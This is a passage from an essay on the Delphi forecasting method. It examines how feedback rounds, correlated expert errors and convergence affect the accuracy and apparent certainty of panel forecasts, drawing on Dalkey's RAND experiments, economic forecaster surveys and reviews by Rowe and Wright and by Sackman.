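A larger shift in the median than this has another cause. Panellists may have learned a new fact or found an argument convincing. The organisers may have reworded the question, or some panellists may have dropped out. Panellists may also have moved towards something other than the median, as in the five-expert example, where they moved towards the mean and the median went from 2040 to 2041.

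In the 1964 study, the median forecast for the item on personality drugs was 2000 in the third questionnaire, with quartiles of 1980 and 2033, and 1983 in the fourth. The two middle estimates in the third questionnaire were at most 53 years apart, so even if the same people had answered both times, movement towards the median could have shifted the median by at most 13 years, but it shifted by 17.

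The panel's median forecast can move without becoming more accurate, since a persuasive argument can be wrong. It can also stay the same even when panelists have learned something, because good arguments for earlier and later dates may cancel out.

### Errors that panellists share

Averaging helps because panellists who predict too early offset those who predict too late. How much it helps depends on whether their errors are independent, meaning that knowing one panellist's error doesn't help predict another's.

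Suppose that each of n panellists has an error variance of σ², none of them leans systematically early or late, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives

variance of the mean = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

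With independent errors, this is σ²/n. A panel with correlated errors therefore has a mean as precise as that of a smaller, independent panel, whose size is

effective number of experts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, attributes this formula to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). For 15 experts with a correlation of 0.5, it gives 15 ÷ 8, or about 1.9. The next table shows how little extra members add once errors are correlated.

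| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 15 experts | 60 experts | Limit for any panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 | 60 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A larger panel gives steadier quartiles, but at a correlation of 0.5 no panel of any size beats two independent experts.

Correlation also narrows the spread. Under the same assumptions, the expected variance of the estimates around their own mean is σ²(1 − r)(n − 1)/n. Suppose 15 experts are each typically off by ten years. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of their estimates is about 9.7 years and their mean is typically off by 2.6 years. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard deviation falls to 6.8 years, but the mean is typically off by 7.3 years. Even before anyone sees feedback, the second panel agrees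 more closely and has the worse forecast.

Experts' errors are correlated before the first round because experts rely on much of the same evidence. Broomell and Budescu quote the statistician Robert Winkler, who listed causes of this dependence: common training and experience, the same data, and similar aids such as statistical procedures. If 15 engineers all base their forecast dates on one published cost projection that is too optimistic, all 15 dates will tend to be too early.

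Experts' forecasts can be correlated even when they use different facts. Broomell and Budescu model each forecast as a weighted average of several pieces of information plus some random error. If one expert looks only at investment in a technology, another only at the number of patents, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.5, the forecasts also have a correlation of 0.5, ignoring the random error. An investment boom that later collapses could mislead both experts.

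Researchers have measured high correlations between experts' judgements. Broomell and Budescu cite an average of 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising pages, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. The formula for the effective number uses the correlation between experts' errors, so these figures can't be used in it. Experts who were always right, for example, would have perfectly correlated judgements but no errors. To measure how errors correlate, researchers need many questions with known answers, which forecasters of one-off technologies rarely have.

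The formula also assumes that the experts as a whole don't lean in one direction. Page gives a fuller version for the expected squared error of the mean:

bias² + variance ÷ n + covariance × (n − 1) ÷ n

Here, bias is the group's average tendency to err in one direction. As the panel grows, the middle term shrinks towards zero, while the bias remains and the covariance term approaches the full covariance. Averaging therefore doesn't remove shared error, whether the panel predicted too early a date because its field is always optimistic or because everyone happened to trust the same bad projection. For a single forecast, the distinction makes little practical difference.

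### Damage to the forecast and damage to the range

Feedback can make a panel's central forecast worse, for instance by drawing people towards a confident but mistaken minority. It can also leave the central forecast just as accurate but make the spread of forecasts useless as a measure of uncertainty, as happened with the five experts.

We can calculate the size of this second kind of damage for the 15 experts with independent errors. A reader who sees their first-round estimates can divide the standard deviation, 9.7 years, by the square root of 14 to find that the mean is typically off by 2.6 years. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range of twice that, or about five years, on either side of the mean would contain the true date about 95% of the time.

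Now suppose the experts move halfway to the mean twice. The mean hasn't changed and is still typically off by 2.6 years. But the standard deviation has fallen to 2.4 years, so the same calculation gives a range of only 1.3 years each way. That range would contain the true date about 38% of the time.

The effective number of experts also falls, but the mean forecast is no less accurate, even though the drop can look like a loss of accuracy. After 15 experts each move halfway to the mean once, the correlation between their errors rises from 0 to about 0.17, and the effective number drops from 15 to 4.5. Each expert has already become more accurate by using the others' estimates, so averaging them again improves accuracy by less.

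Organisers can limit the damage from feedback by publishing the first-round forecasts next to the final ones, but this doesn't help with errors that the panellists shared from the start. If the panellists' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a reader would calculate from the first-round estimates that the mean is typically off by 1.8 years, when the true figure is 7.3. Researchers therefore need to measure how closely a narrow spread is associated with a small error in real panels.

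### When better-informed panellists move less

Defenders of feedback can reply that the mean should improve if panellists who know more keep their forecasts and the rest move towards them. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) reports that more accurate people tend to revise their answers less after seeing other people's. The algebra shows what this argument requires, but experiments are needed to establish whether Delphi panellists behave this way, and why.

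The five-expert panel's mean forecast is 2042, which is six years too late. If the two most accurate experts, at 2035 and 2040, keep their forecasts and the other three move halfway to the mean, the new mean is 2041.1 and the error falls to 5.1 years. If those two move halfway and the other three stay, the mean rises to 2042.9 and the error grows to 6.9 years. If only the expert at 2060 stays and the other four move halfway, the mean rises to 2043.8 and the error to 7.8 years.

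The mean improves if it shifts towards the truth by less than twice its original error. A larger shift leaves it further from the truth, on the other side. The direction of the shift depends on which side of the mean the firm panellists are on, and even a well-informed panellist can be on the opposite side from the truth. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) similarly finds that groups with one highly influential member improve only if that member's estimate is on the same side of the mean as the truth.

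Over many rounds, panellists who move less towards the group have more influence on its final answer. Suppose the organisers report the current mean each round, and panellist i always moves a fraction wᵢ of the way towards it. If each panellist's estimate is divided by their wᵢ, the sum of the results stays the same from round to round. This is because each panellist's term changes by the gap between the mean and their estimate, and those gaps add up to zero. When the panel has converged, its common answer is therefore a weighted average of the first-round forecasts, with weights proportional to 1/wᵢ. A panellist who moves half the fraction that the others do each round has twice the influence of any one of them.

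Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022), in *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks*, give the exact condition for such a weighted average to beat the simple mean. If the first estimates are independent and unbiased, with error variances σᵢ² and final weights vᵢ, social influence improves the mean when

sum of vᵢ²σᵢ² < (sum of σᵢ²) ÷ n²

The best weights for combining experts' forecasts are proportional to 1/σᵢ², where σᵢ is the typical size of expert i's error. The table shows what happens when three experts, one typically off by four years and the other two by eight, revise their forecasts until they agree.

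| Best expert moves, per round | Other two move, per round | Final weights | Typical error of the agreed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4.0 years |
| 20% | 40% | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 3.5 years |
| 10% | 40% | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3.3 years |
| 0% | 40% | 1, 0, 0 | 4.0 years |
| 40% | 20% | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 4.6 years |

The most accurate expert should revise their forecast less than the others do, but should still revise it. If that expert never does, the panel converges on their forecast and gains nothing over the simple mean. If all three experts were equally accurate, no set of weights could beat the simple mean, as Tian and colleagues prove for groups of any size. The panel converges completely in all five cases, so the final spread would be zero whether the forecast had got better or worse.

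Panellists may also hold firm for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Pilgrim and Becker use "calibration" for the tendency of accurate people to have more influence, and "herding" for the same tendency among people with average opinions. In their model, the group's mean becomes less accurate when herding outweighs calibration. Delphi procedures may encourage herding when organisers ask only panellists outside the interquartile range to defend their answers, because those near the middle can keep their estimates without giving a reason.

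An error shared by the whole panel remains no matter which experts hold firm to their estimates. If every estimate is ten years too early because the panel relied on the same mistaken projection, any weighted average of those estimates is also ten years too early.

The reply has a further limit in studies that show experts the median as feedback and also report it as the result. If the five experts see their median of 2040, and the two latest forecasters move halfway towards it while the other three stay put, the mean improves from 2042 to 2039.5 but the median is still 2040. The median can get closer to 2036 only if at least one expert at 2040 or later moves to a date before 2040, and the median alone gives them no reason to do so.

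## Whether a narrow spread predicts a small error

Dalkey tested this in 1968 with questions whose answers he could look up. He paid students at the University of California to estimate figures such as the number of suicides reported in the United States in 1967, usually 20 questions at a sitting. Dalkey measured a group's error as the natural logarithm of its median divided by the true answer, ignoring the sign:

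error = |ln(median ÷ true answer)|

A median of half or double the true figure gives an error of 0.69, and an error of 1 means that the group was wrong by a factor of about 2.7. Logarithms suited the data because guesses on the same question often varied by a factor of 10,000. He measured the spread as the standard deviation of the logarithms of the answers.

### A weak correlation and a straight line

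For individual questions, the correlation between first-round spread and error was 0.26, so spread accounted for only about 7% of the variation in error. But when Dalkey grouped questions with similar spreads and plotted each group's average error against its spread, the points lay close to a straight line through zero, so a group with twice the spread of another also had about twice the average error.

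An invented example shows how both results can hold.

| Spread | Errors on five questions | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0, 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 1.8 | 0.9 |

The average error rises exactly in proportion to the spread. But the correlation across the ten questions is only 0.25, because the errors differ much more within each row than between the rows. In a random pair with one question from each row, the question with the wider spread has the larger error 60% of the time, which is not much better than a coin toss.

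An agency that relies on hundreds of forecasts can expect those with a narrow spread to be more accurate on average, but someone planning around a single forecast date learns little from the spread about how accurate that forecast will be.

Dalkey predicted accuracy better by combining the spread with the students' confidence ratings, which ran from 1 to 5. On questions where the group's average rating was 3 or more, the average error was 0.14 if the standard deviation was below 0.5, and 0.97 if it was between 1 and 1.5. This means the median was typically wrong by about 15% in the first case and by a factor of 2.6 in the second. Some of these average errors come from only a few questions. The ratings were useful only as group averages, since selecting the most confident students didn't produce a more accurate subgroup.

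### How much of the error the students shared

Even a group with no shared error would produce a line like this one. If 14 people each drew a guess at random from a distribution centred on the truth, their median would miss by chance, and by more when the distribution was wider. Dalkey plotted the line this process would give and found that the real errors lay well above it. He reported that stretching the spread scale by a factor of three would put the observed line almost on top of the theoretical one, so the medians were about three times as far from the truth as expected from chance alone.

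He called the excess "bias". If we treat medians like means, the formula for correlated errors suggests that 14 people's errors need a correlation of roughly 0.36 for the group to be typically three times as far off as its spread implies. The group is then about as accurate as two and a half independent people.

Alternatively, Dalkey suggested, each student may have been reporting the middle of a wide range of plausible answers, and these middles lay close together even though the students were very unsure. In two of the experiments, students gave a low, middle and high estimate for each question, which he used to build a probability distribution for each student. The sum of these distributions was on average three times as wide as the spread of the single estimates. If this explanation is right, the errors were about the size that the students' own uncertainty implied. Either way, someone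 who saw only the single estimates would have expected an error about a third of the real size.

### From almanac questions to predictions

Almanac questions already have answers, but forecasts depend on events that haven't happened yet, so Dalkey and Brown (1971) repeated the exercise with predictions in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*. In May 1969, they asked 151 students in eight groups of about 20 to predict figures from less than a month to about six months ahead. Each group answered half of the 40 questions. Dalkey and Brown later found usable answers to 32 of the questions.

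The correlation between first-round spread and error was 0.63 for the predictions, compared with 0.39 for 16 earlier groups that had answered almanac questions, so spread alone accounts for about 40% of the variation in error for predictions and 15% for almanac questions. Combining spread with the group's self-rating raised the correlations to 0.67 and 0.49.

The mix of questions may explain part of the stronger link. One question asked what the British pound would be worth in dollars on 1 October, and the groups' medians were off by less than 3% on average. Another asked how many minutes the first American to leave the landing craft would spend on the surface of the Moon, and the medians were typically off by a factor of five. Anyone who read the financial pages knew roughly what the pound was worth, so those answers were presumably close to each other and to the truth. A few questions of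 this kind can raise the correlation a lot. They show that spread helps to separate things people know from things they don't, but not that it can rank hard questions by difficulty.

The two sets of questions also show why organisers can't apply a threshold from one subject to another. The students agreed more closely on the predictions, with an average first-round standard deviation of 1.4 compared with 1.9 for the almanac questions, yet their average errors were about the same on both sets.

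Better-informed panels may share less error. Dalkey mentions first-round data from a study by Robert Campbell, in which graduate students, some with business experience, forecast 16 economic indices. Their errors were only slightly larger than chance would produce, but there were too few cases for a firm conclusion.

### The spread after feedback

The correlations above are all from the first round, but the range a Delphi study publishes usually comes from the last. Both RAND experiments also plotted error against spread in the second round, after the students had seen the group's median and quartiles. Wider spreads still went with larger errors, but the line was steeper, so a panel with a given spread was further from the truth than one with the same spread in the first round.

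Dalkey and Brown divided the error by the standard deviation for each of their 32 questions. Between the rounds, this ratio rose on 29 questions, by a median factor of 1.8, and fell on the other three. Since the average error had fallen by only about 4%, nearly all of the increase came from the narrower spread. They called this "overconvergence". Dalkey had reached the same view about the almanac questions two years earlier, and warned that the usual link between agreement and accuracy needs modifying when convergence produces the agreement.

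Neither report gives a correlation for the second round, so it isn't clear whether the final spread indicated the less accurate forecasts as well as the first did. It could have, because if panellists moved halfway to the median on every question, every spread would halve but the forecasts would stay in the same order when ranked by spread.

But a fixed-spread rule can erase this ranking. Suppose organisers keep asking each question until its interquartile range is five years or less. Most final ranges will then be a little under five years, whether the panel started with a range of 8 years or 40. The first-round ranges, or the number of rounds each question took, are better indicators of which forecasts are riskiest.

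Forecasts can also converge because new data become available. According to BNP Paribas' *Charts of the Week*, the spread of economists' forecasts for euro-area growth in the current year typically falls from about 0.3 percentage points in January to 0.1 by December. By then, statisticians have published growth figures for the first three quarters and only the fourth is in doubt, so the narrower spread reflects a smaller likely error. A Delphi panel forecasting a technology for 2050 gets no comparable data between rounds.

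### What economists' disagreement leaves out

Economic surveys provide a longer record, and some ask forecasters for both a single figure and the probabilities of different outcomes, such as a 40% chance that prices will rise by 2% to 3%. Researchers can then compare disagreement (the spread of the single figures) with uncertainty (the width of each forecaster's own distribution).

*Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1983) made this comparison for 80 regular participants in a quarterly American survey between 1968 and 1981. The table gives the average standard deviations, in percentage points, for annual growth in gross national product (GNP, before adjusting for inflation) and for inflation. The figures come from the working paper, which appeared four years before the journal article.

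| Time left until the end of the target year | GNP growth: disagreement | GNP growth: uncertainty | Inflation: disagreement | Inflation: uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1½ quarters | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 2½ quarters | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| 3½ quarters | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 4½ quarters | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

At the shortest horizon, the forecasters' uncertainty was more than twice their disagreement. The gap was smaller at longer horizons, and for GNP, disagreement exceeded uncertainty at the longest. Zarnowitz and Lambros also checked whether uncertainty was higher in years when forecasters disagreed more. The eight correlations, one for each combination of horizon and variable, ranged from −0.29 to 0.76. Four were positive and significant at the 10% level. The other four, each based on only 10 to 13 years of data, could have been due to chance.

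We can use the same paper to compare disagreement with actual error. At the longest horizon, the average GNP forecast was too low by 0.92 points in a typical year, and the errors varied around that figure with a standard deviation of 1.33, which gives a typical error of about 1.6 points. About 39 forecasters took part each year. If their errors had been independent, their spread of 1.11 points would have implied a typical error of only 0.18 points in the average forecast, about a ninth of the actual error.

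Much of this shared error probably came from events that nobody on the panel could have foreseen. A sudden rise in oil prices, for instance, pushes every forecast off in the same direction. In a simple model, each forecaster's error has a part that comes from such events and a part that comes from the forecaster's own judgement. If the two are unrelated,

variance of one forecaster's error = variance from shared events + variance from individual judgement

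Disagreement among forecasters measures only part of their uncertainty, because it leaves out the risk of a surprise that affects all their forecasts. It can stand in for total uncertainty when that shared risk is small or stable, but it doesn't show when the risk increases. Binder, McElroy and Sheng, in *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, list Lahiri and Sheng (2010) among several papers that caution against using disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty.

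Later research on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters supports the caution. Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, found that the relationship between disagreement among forecasters and their individual uncertainty was too weak to matter economically, even when the forecasting environment became more or less volatile. The two measures can also respond differently to the same event. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) reports that in American data from after 2012, disagreement grew when inflation moved away from the central bank's target in either direction, while individual forecasters became less certain only when inflation was above it.

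Binder and colleagues followed the European forecasters over horizons of one, two and five years. Average uncertainty nearly always increased with the horizon, but disagreement sometimes fell. In the third quarter of 2009, as the euro area was coming out of a deep recession, forecasts of growth one year ahead had a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points, compared with under 0.3 for growth five years ahead. The five-year forecasts were closer together because most forecasters expected growth to return to around 1.8% in the long run.

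Asking forecasters how uncertain they are doesn't solve the problem either. At the end of 2008, the average forecast for euro-area growth a year ahead was 1.2%, and the typical forecaster's own distribution had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. Growth turned out to be −5.5%, so the average forecast missed by more than ten times that standard deviation.

### Forecasts decades ahead

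None of these studies covers forecasts more than five years ahead, and the RAND predictions covered six months at most. Extending their results to technologies decades away means guessing how disagreement and shared error change over much longer periods.

Shared error very likely grows with the horizon. Over thirty years, wars, recessions, regulatory changes and discoveries that nobody on the panel allowed for can shift a date. The effect on disagreement is less clear. Unlike economic growth, a technology that has never existed has no normal level to return to, so experts may have less reason to agree about it. In the European survey, disagreement about unemployment, the most persistent of the three variables, increased steadily with the horizon. But engineers sometimes have a common default, such as an industry roadmap or a well-known trend line. If they all use it when they have nothing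 better, their distant forecasts may be close together for the same reason that the five-year growth forecasts were.

Spread is also likely to predict accuracy less well in a long-range study than it did for Dalkey and Brown. The students could get the pound's exchange rate almost right from general knowledge, but a list of future technologies has no question that easy. When every question is hard, differences in spread may depend as much on the wording or on who is on the panel as on how much the panelists know.

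Suppose the ratios from the 1969 predictions held for dates, measured in years from the survey. The average first-round error in those predictions was about 0.7 times the average standard deviation, and multiplying by 1.8 for the effect of feedback gives about 1.2. Take a panel surveyed in 2026 whose final median is 2046, with quartiles of 2040 and 2054. On the logarithmic scale, assuming a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so an average-sized error is about 0.6, or a factor of 1.9. An error of that size would put the event in about 2037 or 2064, both outside the quartiles. Experts who know their field may do better than students guessing about the news, but they would be forecasting twenty years ahead instead of six months, which leaves far more time for something to happen that none of them expected.

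## Whether feedback rounds make forecasts more accurate

Researchers test whether feedback brings a panel's median closer to the truth by comparing the panel's answers to checkable questions before and after feedback. Dalkey did this in the same 1968 experiments that linked spread to error.

### Dalkey's medians before and after feedback

Dalkey reported that 89 of the students' group medians (40%) became more accurate after feedback, 51 (23%) became less accurate and 80 stayed the same. Of the medians that changed, 64% moved closer to the truth. In each of the 11 groups, at least as many medians improved as got worse, a result that chance alone would rarely produce.

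Dalkey based his case for the method on these figures, but he admitted that the gain in accuracy was "not particularly impressive" and much smaller than the convergence. Individual students became far more accurate, largely because those with extreme answers moved towards the median, but the errors of the group medians shrank only slightly.

The medians that were furthest off improved the most, while those that were already very accurate tended to get worse. This is partly unavoidable, since a median that is already right cannot improve. Dalkey noted that many of his questions had small errors in the first round, which left little room for improvement. He thought that if organisers could tell which first-round medians were accurate, they might do better to skip the feedback on those questions.

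The students might also have improved just by thinking about the questions again. To test this, Dalkey had two groups answer a second time without feedback, one after a day and the other after half an hour. Neither group improved on balance. Nine medians improved and nine got worse in the one-day group, while four improved and seven got worse in the half-hour group. Both groups then saw the usual feedback before a third round, and Dalkey wrote that they showed definite improvement. His figures show this only for the half-hour group, where nine medians improved and five got worse. In the one-day group, six improved and six got worse. Each group answered only 20 questions, so chance could easily account for differences of this size.

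The largest improvement came from 30 students who gave a low, middle and high estimate for each question. Ten of their medians improved, nine stayed the same and one got worse. Perhaps people who have just thought about a range of answers make better use of feedback, but this experiment had no control group.

Häder (1996), in *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik*, found nearly the same success rate as Dalkey on a different task. Over three rounds, panels of 20 and 32 people, whom he treated as experts, estimated the results of a population survey. The error fell on 37 of the 58 questions and rose on the other 21. It fell in nine out of ten cases on questions with four answer categories, but in only three out of eight on questions with two.

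### Feedback compared with discussion

RAND had devised Delphi as an alternative to meetings, so Dalkey also compared the two. In one experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw the medians and quartiles, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered a third time.

| Change in the median | After feedback | After discussion | From first round to last |
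|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Same | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Less accurate | 4 | 8 | 9 |

After feedback, twice as many medians improved as got worse, while after discussion almost as many got worse as improved. But the discussion always followed the feedback, so the students had already used any information the feedback gave them. In another experiment, two groups of five graduate students each answered half the questions by questionnaire and half in a meeting. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer on 13 of the 20 questions. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time.

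Robert Campbell's study of 16 economic indices produced a much wider margin. Some of his graduate students made forecasts in Delphi groups over four rounds, while others could use any method and talk freely. According to Dalkey, the Delphi forecasts were more accurate for 13 indices and the others for 2. Campbell then brought each group together to discuss four or five of the indices. The two Delphi groups' forecasts got worse in seven of nine cases, while the other two groups' forecasts improved in six of nine.

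Campbell's study is valuable because his students made real forecasts, but a score of 13 to 2 overstates the evidence. All 16 indices described the economy over the same short period, so a group that misjudged its direction would have been wrong about many of them. The study also can't show how much of the advantage came from feedback, because the Delphi groups differed from the others in several ways.

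### What each comparison controls for

Researchers have tested Delphi against several alternatives. A win means something different in each case.

| Delphi's final forecast compared with | What stays the same | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| The same panel's first-round forecast | Questions and, without dropouts, people | Second thoughts, dropouts, news between rounds |
| The average of separate people who answer once | Questions | Different people, more time to think |
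| A group that answers repeatedly without feedback | Questions and number of rounds | Different people |
| A meeting | Questions and usually group size | Anonymity, averaging, different people |

A Delphi panel can be more accurate than a meeting even if feedback doesn't improve its forecast. Suppose the median of some experts' estimates is off by ten years both before and after feedback, and a meeting of similar experts agrees on a date that is off by twelve. The Delphi forecast is two years closer, but the organisers could have had the same result by using the first-round median.

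Comparing the last round with the first is a better test of feedback, but *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* notes that panellists may think harder from the start if they know others will see their answers. Their first-round average would then be harder to beat than that of people who expect to answer only once.

### Rowe and Wright's count of studies

In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments published by then. Delphi was more accurate than a plain average of individual estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in 2, with 2 ties. The average came either from the panel's own first round or from separate people. If Delphi made no difference and the studies were independent, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1% of the time.

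Many of the 12 results in Delphi's favour were weak, however. In *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, Rowe and Wright list five studies that found significant improvements, two of which may have analysed the same data. In five more, Delphi was either better more often than not or better by a margin that chance could explain. Of the other two, Parenté and colleagues (1984) found improvement only in predictions of when an event would happen, not whether it would, and Jolson and Rossow (1971) found it only when panellists answered questions about their own field.

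In two studies, Delphi groups ended up less accurate than their own first-round averages on most items, seven of eight in Gustafson and colleagues (1973) and three of four in Boje and Murnighan (1982). In one of the studies that found no overall difference, all the panellists had the same information, so they had nothing to learn from each other.

Rowe and Wright counted five studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than unstructured meetings, one in which they were less accurate, and two ties. They left out Brockhoff's experiments with bank employees, in which Delphi groups were more accurate than meetings on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts. That result is a problem for a method meant for forecasting, although the forecasts may simply have been harder.

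Comparing Delphi with a group that answers repeatedly without feedback is a more direct test, and the results are worse for Delphi. According to Rowe and Wright, the experiments by Boje and Murnighan and by Parenté and colleagues suggest that feedback was unnecessary or even harmful. Rowe and Wright suspect that the feedback in such experiments contains too little information, since it usually consists of averages without arguments. Boje and Murnighan did pass on some written arguments, but Rowe and Wright think no kind of feedback would have worked for the task in that experiment.

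Sniezek's *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989), which Rowe and Wright count among the 12 wins, also raises doubts about how much feedback contributes. Existing work groups made four real sales forecasts using several methods. All the methods beat the average of the members' earlier individual forecasts. One of the two largest improvements came in the first round of Delphi, before anyone had seen feedback.

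Woudenberg's 1991 review was less favourable. According to Häder, Woudenberg compared 14 studies and concluded that accuracy depended largely on things other than the method, such as the group leader's ability, the participants' motivation and the quality of the instructions. He also questioned a favourable study by Erffmeyer and Lane (1984), who asked groups what equipment a crew stranded on the Moon would need and scored the answers against a list by NASA's experts. Woudenberg doubted that the list was correct. Erffmeyer and Lane's study is one of the five significant wins in Rowe and Wright's count, and the paper that may share its data is another.

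The two reviews can be reconciled if feedback improves forecast accuracy slightly on average, as the count of studies suggests, but matters less than how well the organisers run the study.

The experiments also differ on how many rounds are best. In one study that *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* cites, accuracy rose until the fourth round. In Brockhoff's, it rose until the third and then fell. In RAND's experiment with the ten graduate students, the answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse in the third and fourth. Organisers who continue until the panel agrees may therefore go past the most accurate round.

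### Markets, nominal groups and forecasting teams

Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, tested the four methods on 227 people, in 11 groups per method. In a nominal group, members estimate privately, discuss their estimates and then estimate privately again. In a prediction market, they trade contracts whose value depends on the right answer, and the price serves as the group's estimate. Each group answered ten factual questions with percentages as answers.

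Graefe and Armstrong found no significant difference in accuracy between the four methods. Delphi was more accurate than meetings on two questions and equally accurate on the other eight. It was also more accurate than a simple average of individual estimates, while nominal groups and prediction markets were little better than that average. These results modestly support feedback, though the questions again had known answers. Participants preferred talking to each other in person.

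*Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, a thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes a field experiment in which prediction markets and Delphi performed equally well on long-term forecasting problems. That result can't show that either method improved on the participants' first estimates.

The Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence, had some forecasters work alone and others share information and argue about their reasons in teams. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that ordinary teams beat the combined forecast of the crowd by about 10%, and that prediction markets beat those teams by about 20%. These percentages apparently refer to the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and what happened. Team members could exchange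 far more than the medians and quartiles that Dalkey's students saw, so statistical feedback alone would probably achieve less than a 10% gain.

### Sackman's critique and the replies

RAND, which developed the Delphi method, also published a critique of it. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and related papers, and recommended that companies and governments stop using the method until experiments had shown it was scientifically sound.

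Sackman's objection to Delphi forecasts is hard to answer. People should trust a forecasting method only if somebody has checked its results against independent evidence, and most Delphi studies ask about things that nobody can check for years. Agreement among the panellists is no substitute for this evidence, because the organisers help to produce it by showing everyone the group's answer. Sackman called the result "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Nor is the panellists' expertise enough, since experts and laymen in many cases gave indistinguishable answers. Delphi is cheap, simple and convenient, but Sackman thought these advantages mattered little if the results were untrustworthy.

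He was more cautious about the evidence than about his recommendation. He wrote that he had suggested, but not proven, that most Delphi results were unreliable, and he didn't compare Delphi with other forecasting methods.

Helmer dismissed the report as a vituperative attack based on misconceptions, and *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to responses in 1975. Delphi's defenders can argue that badly run studies don't discredit the method. Rowe and Wright, who cite complaints about the "sloppy execution" of early RAND experiments, make a similar point about later ones in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*. Most of the later experiments use students, artificial questions and feedback that consists only of averages. Rowe and Wright compare this to entering a Pekinese in a race to find out whether dogs are faster than cats. But discounting these simplified experiments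 also means discounting most of the evidence in Delphi's favour.

A better reply is that the alternatives to Delphi also depend on opinion. Someone who needs a date for commercial fusion power has no reliable statistical model, so they have to rely on somebody's judgement. Sackman wanted them to work with social scientists trained in designing questionnaires, who would write clearer questions, but the answers would still be opinions about an event that hasn't happened. The practical choice is between ways of combining these opinions, and the later experiments slightly favour Delphi.

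This is a good defence of using Delphi, but it doesn't answer the objection about accuracy, because the best available way of combining opinions may still produce poor forecasts. Dalkey's experiments provided some of the independent checks Sackman demanded, but only for almanac facts and events a few months away.

### From students to experts on distant technology

Dalkey recognised that critics could call his students naive. He thought experts would probably behave in much the same way, but admitted that the evidence was insufficient.

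Experts may benefit more from feedback rounds than non-experts. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* argues that someone with no idea of Jupiter's diameter has little reason to keep their first guess, so they drift towards an average of equally uninformed guesses. An expert should resist changing an estimate without a good reason. Jolson and Rossow's panels of computer-company staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on almanac questions in their own fields and less accurate on others. Riggs (1983) asked students to predict winning margins in college football games and found that Delphi helped more with a game they knew more about.

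But feedback may not help even when a group knows the subject. In one of Dalkey's experiments, students learned the correct answer after each question. Their individual first-round estimates improved as they went along, but on later questions the group's median no longer improved between rounds. Feedback may similarly add little to the accuracy of an expert panel's first-round forecasts.

Panellists may also have less to tell each other about distant technology than about almanac questions. Asked how many telephones Africa had in 1965, one student may know roughly how many people lived there and another how rare telephones were. Each knows part of the answer, and they can learn something from each other even if they see only the panel's median. No one on a panel in 2026 knows what regulators will decide in 2045 or which prototype will prove too expensive. Experts in the same field have also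 read many of the same papers, so they may be closer to the panel that had no private information to exchange. Rowe and Wright recommend recruiting experts from different specialities, which would at least give them more to learn from one another.

Long-range panels usually have to judge both whether a technology will arrive and when. Parenté and colleagues found that Delphi improved only the answers to "when", which is discouraging for such panels, although the finding comes from a single study.

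### The size of the gain

Counting the studies in which feedback improved or worsened accuracy doesn't measure how large an improvement was, because a 1% cut in error counts the same as a 50% cut. In Dalkey and Brown's short-range predictions, the average error fell by only about 4%. The Good Judgment Project's teams had a 10% advantage, but it was measured on a different scale and came from much richer exchanges.

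For short-range questions, the evidence supports an average improvement of a few per cent, perhaps close to 10% when panellists exchange a lot of useful information. The median can still get worse on any one question, as it did on about a quarter of Dalkey's questions and a third of Häder's. Rowe and Wright warn that the improvement may not be worth the time and expense, although even a small one can be valuable when a lot depends on the forecast. No experiment has measured the gain for forecasts decades ahead.

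Even if the short-range figures applied to such forecasts, the gain would be hard to notice. Suppose a panel surveyed in 2026 gives a first-round median of 2046, with quartiles of 2038 and 2059, and the event happens in 2064. On Dalkey's logarithmic scale, cutting the error by 4% would move the median about half a year later, and cutting it by 10% would move it a little over a year. If the spread also fell as much as it did for Dalkey and Brown's students, the quartiles after the 4% improvement would be about 2042 and 2053. The interquartile range would shrink from 21 years to 11, but the median would still be more than 17 years too early.

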